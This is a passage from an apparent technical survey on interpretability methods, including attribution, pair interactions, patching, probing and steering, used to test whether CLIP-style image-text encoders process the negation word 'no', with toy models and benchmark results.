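In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In a version closer to negation, called token in context, a token determines the label only if a second special token is also present. The table shows the proportion of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top token for the single cue and the top two for the pair. The ranges cover the three datasets. LIME, the last method, removes many random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results.

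| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

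Gradient times input found every single-token cue in the LSTM but missed many in BERT. The gradient norm did far better on BERT than on the LSTM. The results also depended on details that papers often leave out. Integrated gradients with a padding baseline found BERT's single-token cue 79% of the time on one set of reviews and 28% on the other. Averaging the gradient's signed entries instead of taking its norm cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

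Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy. CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer with residual connections, so the gradient norm is a reasonable first choice for detecting whether "no" matters at all. But the norm has no sign, so it cannot distinguish reading from shifting or erasing. Each result also comes from a single training run, and a token that determines a label is a much stronger cue than "no" is in an ordinary caption.

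*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) planted a cue more like "no", in that it was a short function word. It gave reviews random labels, changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and trained a model that reached over 97% accuracy. Only the articles could explain that accuracy, yet they made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The test used attention weights rather than gradients, but it shows that a model can depend completely on short function words while giving them only about average attention.

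Cues with a weaker effect are harder to find. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names that always appeared with the same sentiment in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Putting a name into reviews of the opposite sentiment lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 33 percentage points from an average of 77%. Integrated gradients distinguished these names from random ones less well than LIME or their new method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to the tokens. They warn that their method can mislead when a model reads the whole sentence, because the information may accumulate at a later token such as the full stop. CLIP's end-of-text marker is designed to collect information this way.

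*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether attributions track how much a model uses its inputs, by planting shortcuts in image classifiers at four rates. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, it should rely less on real concepts such as facial features, and their average attribution should fall. On a dataset of faces, it rose instead for PCBM, a method that fits a simple surrogate model to named concepts. The correlation between average attribution size and accuracy without the shortcut was −0.84, because the surrogate's weights became very large when the classifier had stopped using the concepts. On a second dataset, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant. The failure is specific to PCBM, but it shows that the size of an attribution can increase as a model's use of the input decreases.

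The most direct evidence on low attribution values comes from *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026). Xie and Al-Moubayed applied attribution to internal features of GPT-2, using minimal pairs with known differences. When the change inserted a sentiment signal, attribution identified the affected features with an AUROC of 0.792, which is the probability that an affected feature ranks above an unaffected one (0.5 is chance). When the change deleted a signal, the AUROC was 0.520. They suggest that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. If the same is true of words in CLIP, a high value for "no" is moderately good evidence that the word has some effect, but a low value is only weak evidence that the model ignores it.

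There is less work on real negation. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) studied how language models handle negative prefixes and suffixes. On a sentiment task, attributions showed these affixes flipping a word's sentiment, but on a task about negation itself, the attributions had no clear pattern.

None of these tests uses a dual encoder or plants a negation. One could build such a test by fine-tuning three copies of CLIP on the same images with different captions. The first copy would train on captions with "no" that match their pictures. The second would train on captions with "no" assigned at random, so that the word carried no information. The third would train on captions where "no" is always false, which rewards a uniform shift. Negation margins would confirm that each copy had learned the intended behavior. If attribution could then sort the copies on new captions, it would have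 passed a relevant test for the first time.

### The case for using it anyway

Attribution fails in the toy models partly because they deliberately include awkward cases. In the family s = vo(1 − kn), where "no" only counteracts the noun, integrated gradients from zero gives "no" a share of k/2 for k up to 2. The share passes 0.5 exactly when the margin turns positive. If real models differed mostly in k, the share would be a good measure of how well they handle negation. Nobody has shown that they differ this way, and CoN-CLIP doesn't fit the family, but a new fine-tuning method that avoids collapse might produce models that do.

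*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the common objection that popular methods, including integrated gradients, give importance to variables with no statistical association to the target. This objection has less force for negation. In a balanced set of captions and pictures, "no" doesn't predict by itself whether a caption is true, and it matters only in combination with the noun. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) likewise says that negation in a sentiment model should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies. If the question is what a model uses, a method that gave "no" zero importance because it lacks an association with the target would be wrong about any model that reads the word.

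The more practical argument is that attributions can help diagnose a failure once the margin has revealed it. Suppose two models both have a margin of −0.07. With the affirmative caption as the baseline, the difference in attribution to "no" between the matched pictures is 0 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. The first model gives no useful response to the negation. The second responds in the right direction, but the effect of "no" is too small to outweigh the noun's effect in favor of the wrong picture. The second case resembles the language models that Zhou and colleagues studied, where later attention layers override components that handle negation correctly. Switching off those layers' attention raised one model's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% without training. Training on more negated captions might be the better remedy for the first model, while an intervention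 inside the encoder would be worth trying on the second.

Attribution can also help with screening because it takes little compute. A researcher with 100,000 captions and no matched pictures could compute the gradient norm at every negation word and look first at the captions where it is unusually high or low. The toy models and the planted-cue tests suggest that many of those captions will be false leads, so each one still needs a direct test.

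## Attributing the score to pairs of words and image regions

The attributions so far give "no" a single number for each picture. But the similarity score is a sum of products. With both vectors scaled to length one,

s(I, T) = Σ_k v̂_k(I) û_k(T)

and every term multiplies something about the image by something about the caption. However "no" changes the caption's vector, the effect on the score depends on the image features that the change is multiplied by. A single number for the word adds up these effects over the whole picture. Suppose "no" lowers the score by 0.04 through the image patch that shows a dog and raises it by 0.04 through the grass around the dog. The total is zero, just as it is for a word that the model ignores.

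Moeller and colleagues therefore divide the score among pairs, each made up of one text token and one image patch. They call this a second-order method because it measures how two parts of the input act together.

### Deriving the pair values

The method has two baselines, a reference image I′ and a reference text T′, and starts from four scores:

D = s(I, T) − s(I′, T) − s(I, T′) + s(I′, T′)

D is the part of the score that requires both the real image and the real caption. In the earlier example of the two parks, let the park without dogs be the reference image and "there are some dogs" the reference text. Then D = 0.25 − 0.18 − 0.28 + 0.20 = −0.01, so replacing "some" with "no" lowers the dog picture's score by 0.01 more than the other picture's. Moeller and colleagues use a black image and padding tokens instead. They divide D among the pairs as follows:

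1. Let x_i be one number in the image input and y_j one number in the text input. Move both inputs along straight lines from the baselines to the real values. D is then the double integral of the mixed derivative ∂²s/∂x_i∂y_j, summed over all i and j. This derivative measures how the effect of a small change in the text depends on the image.
2. The two encoders are separate, so the mixed derivative is a sum of products, Σ_k (∂v̂_k/∂x_i)(∂û_k/∂y_j). One factor depends only on the image and the other only on the text, which splits the double integral into two single ones.
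3. Average each factor along its own path. The results are the integrated Jacobians J^I and J^T. (A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.)
4. Multiply by the distances from the baselines: A_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(y_j − y′_j) Σ_k J^I_ki J^T_kj.
5. Add up the entries that belong to the same patch and the same token.

The pair values sum to D, apart from a small numerical error. They therefore sum to the score only when the baseline scores are near zero.

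The method works out how much each patch contributes to the image vector and how much each token contributes to the caption vector, then takes the dot product of each patch's contribution with each token's. If the dog patch contributes (0.3, 0.1), the grass (−0.1, −0.3) and "no" (−0.1, −0.1), the values for "no" are −0.04 with the dog and 0.04 with the grass, as in the example above. Adding up a token's values over all patches gives its ordinary integrated gradients attribution, computed on the picture's score minus the black image's score.

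Moeller and colleagues usually apply the method at the second-to-last layer of each encoder, because going back to the inputs takes a lot of computation. Like the late-layer methods discussed earlier, it could then attribute some of the effect of "no" to "dogs".

The problem is worse for TCLIP, a method from *What does CLIP see per token?* (Khan and Lee, 2026) that needs less compute and uses no gradients. TCLIP compares the final vector at each token directly with the vector at each image patch. For a given image, its map for "no" must be the same in "there are no dogs" and "there are no cars", because the encoder computes the vector at "no" without using the words after it.

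### Tests with objects

Moeller and colleagues tested whether pair values reflect what CLIP matches, using COCO images with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once. The value between an object's name and the box around that object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The value between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, or 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. CLIP's score therefore often falls for a mismatch as well as rising for a match.

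They also replaced one object in a true caption with a plausible wrong one. On 100 hand-made COCO examples, the similarity score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the attribution between the object's name and its box. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%.

These tests swap objects and never add or remove a negation word, but they still help in interpreting a value for "no". In a model that uses the negation, "no" should have a negative value at an image patch showing a dog. But about two thirds of ordinary mismatches also have negative values, so a negative value alone is weak evidence. To be stronger evidence, it has to be clearly more negative than the value for "some" or "the" in the same position.

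Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, set negative pair values to zero, describing them as generally considered unreliable. This worked best for predicting where people look in a picture while they listen to a sentence. In a test of negation, zeroing them would remove the expected signal, as it does in Grad-ECLIP.

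The gaze study shows that words other than nouns can have meaningful pair values. It used 18 pictures with sentences such as "The boy will eat the cake". In all four CLIP models tested, "eat the" gave the cake more attribution relative to the other objects than "move the" did. However, Shankar and colleagues encoded each sentence whole, so the word "cake" could affect the gradients at "eat".

### FIxLIP

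Hiding parts of the input is another way to get pair values. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced a method called FIxLIP that hides random sets of words and patches, records the similarity score each time and fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ e₀ + Σ_i e_i + Σ_{i,j} e_ij

The first sum runs over all visible words and patches, and e_i is the main effect of word or patch i. The second sum runs over all visible pairs, including pairs of two words or two patches. The user chooses the probability q that each word or patch stays visible. At q = 0.5, every combination of visible words and patches has equal weight.

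The fitted pair values are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after a measure of voting power. Each one equals the score with both parts of the pair visible, minus the two scores with only one part visible, plus the score with neither, averaged over all the ways of hiding everything else. This is the same four-score difference as D, applied to a single pair.

FIxLIP needs many scores, but a dual encoder can compute them efficiently because it encodes images and texts separately. After encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts, it can score all one million pairs. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million scores per example.

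The comparison of methods uses a grid of four pictures and a text naming one to four of the objects. The measure is the share of the total interaction size that has the right sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative between a word and the other pictures. Random values score 0.25. The following results are for a small CLIP model.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
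|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values, one per token or patch | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, q = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods that give one number per word or patch perform close to chance with four objects because they cannot show which word goes with which picture. Both methods that score pairs of words and image regions pass the test easily.

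FIxLIP did better than the other methods at finding which sets of words and patches give high or low scores. It also predicted the scores of randomly masked inputs best, but its formula is fitted to do that. Baniecki and colleagues think Moeller and colleagues' method does worse on these tests because it leaves out main effects and pairs within the text or within the image. The main effect of "no" is useful for studying negation because it can reveal a model in which "no" shifts every picture's score equally. That shift cancels out of D if the black image's score shifts too.

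### The toy models in pairs

The toy models from the previous section show what pairs add. Let p be 1 if a dog patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. As before, o and n stand for the presence of "dog" and "no". With q = 0.5, the values are:

| Model | Score | "no" with dog patch | "dog" with dog patch | One number for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | po | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifts | po + 0.5n | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
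| Erases | po(1 − n) − 0.5n | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Reads | po(1 − 2n) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

For "no" and the dog patch in the reading model, all four scores are 0 if "dog" is hidden, so the difference is 0. If "dog" is visible, the score is −1 with both "no" and the patch, 1 with the patch alone, and 0 without the patch, so the difference is −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2. The average of the two differences is −1.

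The last column reduces FIxLIP's values to one number per word by adding q times the word's pair values to its main effect. By size alone, the shifting and reading models tie at 0.5 and the erasing model is highest. The pair values distinguish all three of these models, but not the shifting model from the ignoring one. Those two rank pictures identically and differ in the main effect of "no" (0.5 against 0).

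Integrated Jacobians with zero baselines give the same pair values as FIxLIP for these four models. For the saturated reader, however, both of their values are −0.5, because they use gradients at inputs that no caption can produce. FIxLIP only shows or hides words, so it gives the same values for the saturated reader and the plain one.

### The application to BiomedCLIP

BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-style model trained on fifteen million images and captions from the biomedical literature. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) applied FIxLIP to it and found that the tokenizer broke up medical terms. "Saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, became "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", and the attribution was scattered across them. The paper's version, ParseFIxLIP, uses a grammar parser to group tokens and hides or shows each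 group as a unit.

On short captions, grouping raised the average gap between the insertion and deletion curves from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41. On long captions, ungrouped tokens did slightly better on this measure, but the fit became unstable because 50,000 masks were too few for so many parts. In the explanations, BiomedCLIP also appeared to rely on arrows and printed text in the images, often more than on the disease.

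Rymarski and colleagues do not examine negated findings. The closest they come is swapping "left" and "right" in a single caption. Their grouping could also hide the role of a negation word. One of their settings treats "the right kidney", including the article, as a single unit and would probably do the same with "no pleural effusion", so "no" would not have its own value. Their "words" setting avoids this because it only joins pieces of the same word.

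A merged phrase can still be informative. In the toy models, the pair value between the unit "no dog" and the dog patch is 1 if the model ignores or shifts, 0 if it erases and −1 if it reads. The sign shows whether the phrase as a whole and the object together raise or lower the score, but not what "no" contributed.

### Negation joins three things

In the reading model, "dog" and the dog patch have a pair value of 0, even though the model connects them strongly and "no" reverses that connection. Multiplying out the score gives po − 2pno, and the second term involves the negation word, the object word and the region together. FIxLIP has no term for three parts, so it spreads the −2 over the three possible pairs, −1 for each. For "dog" and the dog patch, this −1 cancels the 1 from the first term.

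The missing term also makes the fitted formula inaccurate. In the reading model, the formula is off by 0.25 for every combination of visible parts. In a model where negation has a weaker effect, such as po(1 − 1.2n), the error can give a patch's effect the wrong sign. In this model the dog patch correctly lowers the score of "no dog" by 0.2, but the fitted formula has the patch raising it by 0.1.

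Baniecki and colleagues mention one example of a possible three-part interaction, between the word "town" in the caption and two patches showing the letters of that word on a sign. FIxLIP doesn't measure interactions among more than two parts, but a newer method does. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) compute a patch's attribution with different sets of words visible and then measure how two words jointly affect it. In the reading model, the dog patch's effect on the score is 1 with "dog" alone, −1 with "no dog" and 0 with "no" alone or no words. The joint effect is −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2, which equals the three-part term. The joint effect is −1 for the erasing model and 0 for the shifting model.

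This works only if the underlying attribution keeps negative values. The paper's word-pair example uses Grad-ECLIP, which would replace the −1 for "no dog" with 0. The reading model's joint effect would then be −1, the same as the erasing model's. The paper includes negation only in a small test on a language model, and its examples for image-text models use pairs such as "black" and "dog".

A simpler remedy is to keep the object word visible and hide only "no" and the patches. With "dog" always present, the reading model becomes p − 2pn, which has no three-part term, and the pair value for "no" and the dog patch is −2. The same approach can test whether a model applies "no" to the right object. For "a cat but no dog" and a picture of both animals, the test keeps both nouns visible and compares the pair values for "no" and each animal's patches. If the model applies "no" correctly, the value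 should be strongly negative for the dog and near zero for the cat.

### Absence has no region

When the caption "there are no dogs" is true, the image has no dog patch, so the pair values for "no" and "dogs" can only fall on other things, such as grass, benches and a path. Hiding the grass does not test whether the model detects that dogs are absent, because the caption remains true.

The black reference image causes a related problem. It contains no dogs either, so a model that handled the caption perfectly might give it a high score. With a baseline score so far from zero, the pair values would no longer add up to roughly the picture's score. For a true negated caption, they could sum to almost zero because the model handled the negation well.

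If a picture doesn't contain the object, a bright region in its attribution map does not show that the model detected the absence. For "no racket" and an empty tennis court, the map might highlight the court simply because CLIP associates courts with rackets. Moeller and colleagues looked at cases where less than 20% of the positive attribution for an object's name fell inside the object's bounding box. About half came from scenes where certain things usually appear together, such as sports courts, bathrooms and offices.

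Pair values are therefore easier to interpret when the picture contains the denied object, because we know which region to look at and expect "no" to have a negative value there.

### Captions with hidden words

Both pair methods also depend on inputs unlike the captions CLIP was trained on. FIxLIP hides a word by making the text encoder's attention skip it. Hiding "no" in "there are no dogs" leaves "there are dogs", a normal caption with the opposite meaning, but hiding "dogs" leaves "there are no". At q = 0.5, only one in 16 masks leaves all four words visible. Integrated Jacobians have a similar problem because their paths pass through mixtures of real words and padding.

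Baniecki and colleagues recommend a higher q to keep the inputs closer to normal, and at q = 0.7 the full caption is visible about 24% of the time. But q also changes the pair values. In the reading model, the value for "dog" and the dog patch is 0.4 at q = 0.3, 0 at q = 0.5 and −0.4 at q = 0.7. The value falls, even though the model is the same, because a higher q makes the word "no" visible more often when the method measures the effect of "dog".

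FIxLIP can also discard "no" before it computes any pairs. A picture of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens make 25,425 pairs, so for larger models one of FIxLIP's shortcuts keeps only the patches and tokens with the largest one-number attributions. It would keep five tokens of a ten-token caption. If a model used "no" but its total attribution was small, as in the example of the dog and the grass, this shortcut would remove the word. FIxLIP's other shortcut is safer for negation because it keeps every pair of a word and a patch.

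## Checking the result by changing words, images and activations

Attribution divides a score among words, or among pairs of words and image regions. A more direct check is to change one thing and measure the score again. Researchers have done this with the word, the image and the text encoder's activations, and each kind of change shows something different about "no".

| Check | What a positive result establishes |
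|---|---|
| Swap "no" for "some" | The word changes the score |
| Swap an image with the object for one without it | The model ranks images correctly under a negated caption |
| Copy activations from one caption's run into another's | Which layers and positions carry the word's effect |
| Train a linear probe on the activations | Negated and affirmative captions have different activations |
| Push the activations in a chosen direction | A change of this kind could improve the rankings |

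### Swapping the word

Replacing "no" with "some" takes one more pass through the text encoder and gives the exact effect of "no", relative to "some", on the score for any image. If "no" has a low attribution and the score barely changes, both on images with the object and on images without it, the model does ignore the word. If the score clearly changes, the low attribution has missed an effect, as gradient times input does in the saturated toy model.

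To decide what counts as a clear change, we need to know how much harmless rewording changes the result. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to rank COCO photographs by similarity to various queries, then measured how well the rankings agreed. The correlation was 0.95 after trivial rewording and 0.27 between unrelated queries. It was 0.94 between "a X" and "no X", where X is an object such as a dog, so adding the negation changed the ranking about as little as rewording did.

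The best-known set of word swaps for image-text models is the existence part of VALSE, a benchmark of linguistic skills. It has 505 images, each with a true caption and a false one (the foil) that differ in whether they contain the word "no". The foil contains "no" in 249 cases and the true caption in 256, so a model that always chose the caption without "no" would score about 49%.

CLIP does only slightly better than that. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt measured an accuracy of 0.686 after inserting "some" into captions such as "There are giraffes" so that both captions had the same number of tokens. The insertion hardly changed the accuracy, which had been 0.691. On 295 of the 490 examples they kept, the two captions' scaled CLIP scores differed by at most 1, or about 0.01 in cosine similarity.

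A wrong answer on VALSE can have causes other than a failure to process "no". Among images that show the object named in the caption, Quantmeyer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the object's size and CLIP's preference for the true caption. When they left out objects that filled less than a tenth of the image, accuracy rose to 0.85. CLIP may have failed to recognise many of the small objects, in which case it would also have had trouble with the affirmative caption.

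Medical captions allow a word swap that controls for this. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, built MedNeg-Bench, a benchmark that replaces a negated finding with an affirmative phrase for the same state, such as "aerated alveoli" for "no pneumonia". It has 6,965 pairs of multiple-choice questions, with both questions in each pair about the same chest X-ray. A model that handled negation as well as affirmation should do about equally well on both, but all seven medical models did worse on the negated version. For ordinary CLIP the gap was 15.4 percentage points.

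The paired phrases do not match perfectly, because "sharp costophrenic angles", the replacement for "no pleural effusion", describes one visible sign that fluid is absent. But the unusual wording should, if anything, make the affirmative questions harder. The bigger limitation is that this swap rarely works outside medicine because, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, "no car" has no affirmative equivalent.

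Even a perfect score on VALSE would not show whether a model uses negation words. In all these tests, the model chooses the best of several captions for one image, and the example of the two parks showed that a model can choose every caption correctly while ranking every pair of images in the wrong order.

### Swapping the image

We can test whether the model uses "no" correctly by keeping the caption fixed and changing the image. Alshehri and colleagues did this with the query "no X" and COCO photographs that did or did not contain X. They measured the probability that a photograph without X scores higher than one with X. This is the share of image pairs with a positive negation margin, except that the images in each pair also differ in ways unrelated to X.

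| Model | Correctly ordered pairs for "no X" |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.2% |
| NegCLIP | 9.3% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on NegBench's training data | 12.7% |
| NegCLIP, fine-tuned on the same data | 10.9% |
| CoN-CLIP | 17.2% |
| NegationCLIP (Park and colleagues' model) | 19.0% |

With the query "a X", CLIP ranks the photograph that contains X higher in 88% of pairs. If "no" had no effect on the ranking, CLIP would rank the photograph without X higher for "no X" in the other 12% of pairs. It does so in 11.2%.

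Fine-tuning on NegBench's data raised CLIP's accuracy on COCO multiple choice by about 15 points, but this measure by only 1.5 points. Most of what the model learned helps it choose between captions rather than between images.

However, people rarely search for just "no X", and fine-tuned models do somewhat better on longer captions. On COCO-Confusion, where queries also name an object that should be present, Kim and colleagues report a mean average precision of 63.2 for unmodified CLIP, 68.8 for the model fine-tuned on NegBench's data and 72.9 for NegationCLIP. These differences are approximate because the models may not all have started from the same version of CLIP.

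In a test directly relevant to attribution, Alshehri and colleagues also compared the images with the difference between the text vectors for "not X" and "X". This measures how much adding "not" changes each image's score. In 70% of pairs, the change was more favourable to the photograph without X.

Integrated gradients would attribute this change to the negation if the affirmative caption were the baseline. Comparing the signed attributions between two images would therefore give the right answer about 70% of the time, even though the model ranks only about 11% of pairs correctly. CLIP's "no" usually changes the score in the right direction, as it did in the example of the two parks, but by far too little to outweigh the effect of the noun.

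Swapping in an unrelated image can also test whether an answer depends on the image. Pokhrel and colleagues ran this control on NAES, their method that scores the denied object separately. When they took the evidence about objects from a random donor image, accuracy on COCO questions whose correct answer is purely negative ("No car is present") fell from 84.5% to 48.6%, while accuracy on questions with an affirmative answer fell only from 76.6% to 75.1%. The method's success with negation therefore depends on evidence from the right image.

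The same control shows that 25% is the wrong chance level for these questions. Without an image, NAES got 50.0% of the purely negative answers right and none of the affirmative ones, apparently because it then favoured negative options.

### Judging search results without labels

Ordinary retrieval benchmarks also keep the caption fixed and compare images, but their labels miss many valid images. NegBench counts only one photograph as correct for "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight", although COCO contains several that fit. CLIP's top result is the labeled photograph for 24% of queries.

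Sammani and colleagues used a multimodal judge instead of labels. For each retrieved image, it checks whether the image fits the scene and, if so, whether the denied object is present. The first two columns below give the judge's results for the top image. The third is their ratio, the share of fitting images that also meet the negation.

| Model | Fits the scene | Fits and lacks the denied object | Share of fitting images that lack it |
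|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on NegBench's data | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |

Sammani and colleagues report that only NegCLIP clearly beats the other models. Nearly all of its gain comes from finding the right scene. When the scene is right, NegCLIP avoids the negated object about as often as plain CLIP does. The combined score is therefore a fair measure of how useful a search tool is, but a poor measure of how well it handles negation.

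The judge can also make mistakes. The study used three sizes of Qwen3-VL, which gave similar results, but models from one family may share the same errors. Errors are most likely when an object is small or half-hidden, because the judge could miss it and count the negation as satisfied.

### Following the effect through the layers

If "no" changes the score, the next step is to find out how its effect reaches the end-of-text marker. Quantmeyer and colleagues were the first to trace this in CLIP, using activation patching, which they call causal tracing. Suppose the picture shows giraffes, so the caption with "some" is true and the caption with "no" is the foil:

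1. Run both captions and record the difference in score, d = s(true caption) − s(foil). Save the foil's activations at every layer and position.
2. Run the true caption again, but at one layer and one position replace its activation with the one saved from the foil.
3. Measure how far the score falls, d* = s(true caption) − s(patched run).
4. Divide to get the causal tracing effect, d*/d.

An effect of 1 means that this activation accounts for the whole score difference between the captions, and 0 means it accounts for none of it. For example, suppose "there are some giraffes" scores 0.28 and "there are no giraffes" scores 0.25, so d = 0.03. If copying the activation at "no" after layer 2 lowers the score from 0.28 to 0.256, then d* = 0.024 and the effect is 0.8. If copying it after layer 8 lowers the score only to 0.279, the effect is 0.001/0.03, or about 0.03. When the true caption contains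 the negation, the captions swap roles.

The effect equals 1 by construction at both ends of the encoder, so only the path between them is a finding. At the embeddings, the captions differ only in the token "no", so copying it turns one caption into the other. After the last layer, the end marker alone determines the text vector, so copying it also gives an effect of 1.

Quantmeyer and colleagues found the following path on examples that CLIP got clearly right:

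| Layers | Where the effect is |
|---|---|
| 0 (the embeddings) to 3 | Almost entirely at "no" |
| 4 to 7 | Mainly at the last two positions, the full stop and the end marker |
| 8 to 12 | Concentrated at the end marker |

The effect at "no" drops sharply at layer 4. In the middle layers, no single position restores more than 60% of the difference, so the information is spread across several positions. The drop is consistent with the attention heads, since the head that attends most selectively to "no" is in layer 4 and moves information from "no" to the full stop.

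This supports the earlier suspicion about late-layer attributions. Grad-ECLIP, CLIP4DM and Towhee's default all start at layer 5 or later, when most of the effect has moved away from the position of "no". These methods should therefore give "no" a low value even on the examples that CLIP gets right, and some of its effect may appear at the full stop. Attributions at the token embeddings don't have this problem.

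The information may take a different path in other kinds of captions. All the VALSE captions in the study end in a full stop, but many search queries do not, so in those queries the information would have to pass through another position.

When the true caption contains the negation, the first token of the noun also carries part of the effect, mostly in the middle layers. Quantmeyer and colleagues speculate that confirming an absence requires searching the whole image, and that a stronger representation of the noun could help. But CLIP's text encoder processes a caption the same way whatever the image. The difference must therefore come from which captions are in each group, or from how the image vectors weight the same change in the text vector. One caption, "There are no people.", recurs often enough to distort another of the study's correlations.

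### The limits of patching

The patching score becomes unstable when d is close to zero. If the two captions' scores differ by only 0.002, a change of 0.003 gives an effect of 1.5. Quantmeyer and colleagues therefore made their map from the 153 examples where CLIP preferred the true caption by a clear margin, which were less than a third of the data.

They are cautious about the result for a related reason. Researchers developed these methods to locate abilities that a model shows reliably, such as recalling simple facts, and CLIP does not handle negation reliably. When CLIP fails, there may be no effect to trace, so the method cannot compare successes with failures. The attention results described earlier also showed that how much the heads attend to "no" doesn't explain the failures.

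Like the "some" baseline, patching requires captions of equal length, so another word must replace "no". The result measures the effect of "no" relative to that word, which should be as neutral as possible.

Finally, d compares two captions for one image, so patching can find the activations that make the model sensitive to "no" but can't show whether they help it use the word correctly. Comparing images as well would be easy, because a patched run produces a text vector that can be compared with any number of them. In the example of the two parks, the affirmative caption gives the park with dogs a lead of 0.08, and "no" reduces the lead to 0.07. If patching one activation reduces it to 0.072, that activation carries 80% of the effect of "no" on the lead.

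### Later patching and what it has been used for

Abbasi and colleagues repeated the experiment on CLIP's text encoder with 5,013 pairs of chest X-ray captions covering 13 findings and found much the same pattern. The effect was concentrated in layers 0 to 3, dropped sharply at layer 4, then gradually recovered as it built up at the end marker.

The studies' agreement is reassuring because their captions are so different, though both traced CLIP rather than a separate medical model. Abbasi and colleagues' comparison also isolates negation less well, because they replaced "no" with "severe", as in "There is severe edema", so the captions differ in severity too. Some of the measured effect may come from the word "severe".

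NAST uses the patching scores to guide fine-tuning. It averages the scores for each layer, rescales the averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and multiplies each layer's training gradient by its rescaled average raised to a power β. Layers with high scores therefore change the most. On a test where the model chooses the correct description from a set of similar ones, usually five to seven in all, accuracy rose from 24.6% for plain CLIP to 55.6% with NAST.

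Most of that gain probably comes from the training data. When Abbasi and colleagues trained both methods on the same subset of data, NegBench's method reached 52.1% and NAST reached 54.3%. Accuracy rises by a similar amount, from 53.8% to 55.6%, when β is raised from 0.1, where most of the weights are nearly equal, to the chosen value of 0.5. Patching thus seems to have added about two points. To show that it found the right layers, one would also need to train with the same weights assigned to layers at random.

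*Omni-NegCLIP* provides separate evidence that the early layers process negation. Fine-tuning the front layers of CLIP's text encoder improved accuracy on negation much more than fine-tuning the later ones. But the best layers to train are not necessarily the ones that process negation in the original model. Quantmeyer and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which being able to edit a fact at a layer did not imply that the model stored it there.

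Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers of language models carries the negated meaning to the last token, as it does in CLIP. In language models, the meaning arrives there as an affirmative alternative. For "not gas" the attention output promotes "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" it promotes "inland". CLIP would benefit from such a conversion, since it matches affirmative descriptions well. But "no dogs" has no obvious affirmative counterpart, and the patching studies cannot show whether CLIP performs any such conversion.

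### What a probe can detect

Sammani and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on CLIP's activations at the end marker to distinguish 4,000 COCO captions from negated versions written by a language model. At layer 4, the probe was at least 99% accurate on new captions for three sizes of CLIP. This is also the layer where patching shows the effect reaching the end marker.

So CLIP encodes whether a caption contains a negation, but it may not use that information to rank images. A probe can easily detect a component that all negated captions share, even if that component only causes the uniform shift described earlier, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

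Even if the component shifted some images' scores more than others, that would not be enough, because it would change the rankings for "no dogs" and "no cars" in the same way. The correct changes depend on which object the caption denies.

The probe's accuracy may also reflect wording more than meaning. Sammani and colleagues asked the language model to vary its negations, so the probe can't rely on a single phrase. But the negated captions still contain words such as "no" and "without", and most of the originals presumably don't, so a probe that only detected such words would do very well.

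Harder tests could distinguish between these possibilities. One could train the probe on some negation words and test it on others, or include captions like "a no parking sign" that contain "no" but don't negate anything in the picture. The most relevant test would use pairs such as "a cat but no dog" and "a dog but no cat", where the probe has to identify which animal is negated.

### Steering the activations

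Steering goes beyond a probe because it changes the score. Sammani and colleagues take the probe's weights at each layer, scale them to length one to get a direction w, and replace the end marker's activation h with

(1 − α) h + α ‖h‖ w

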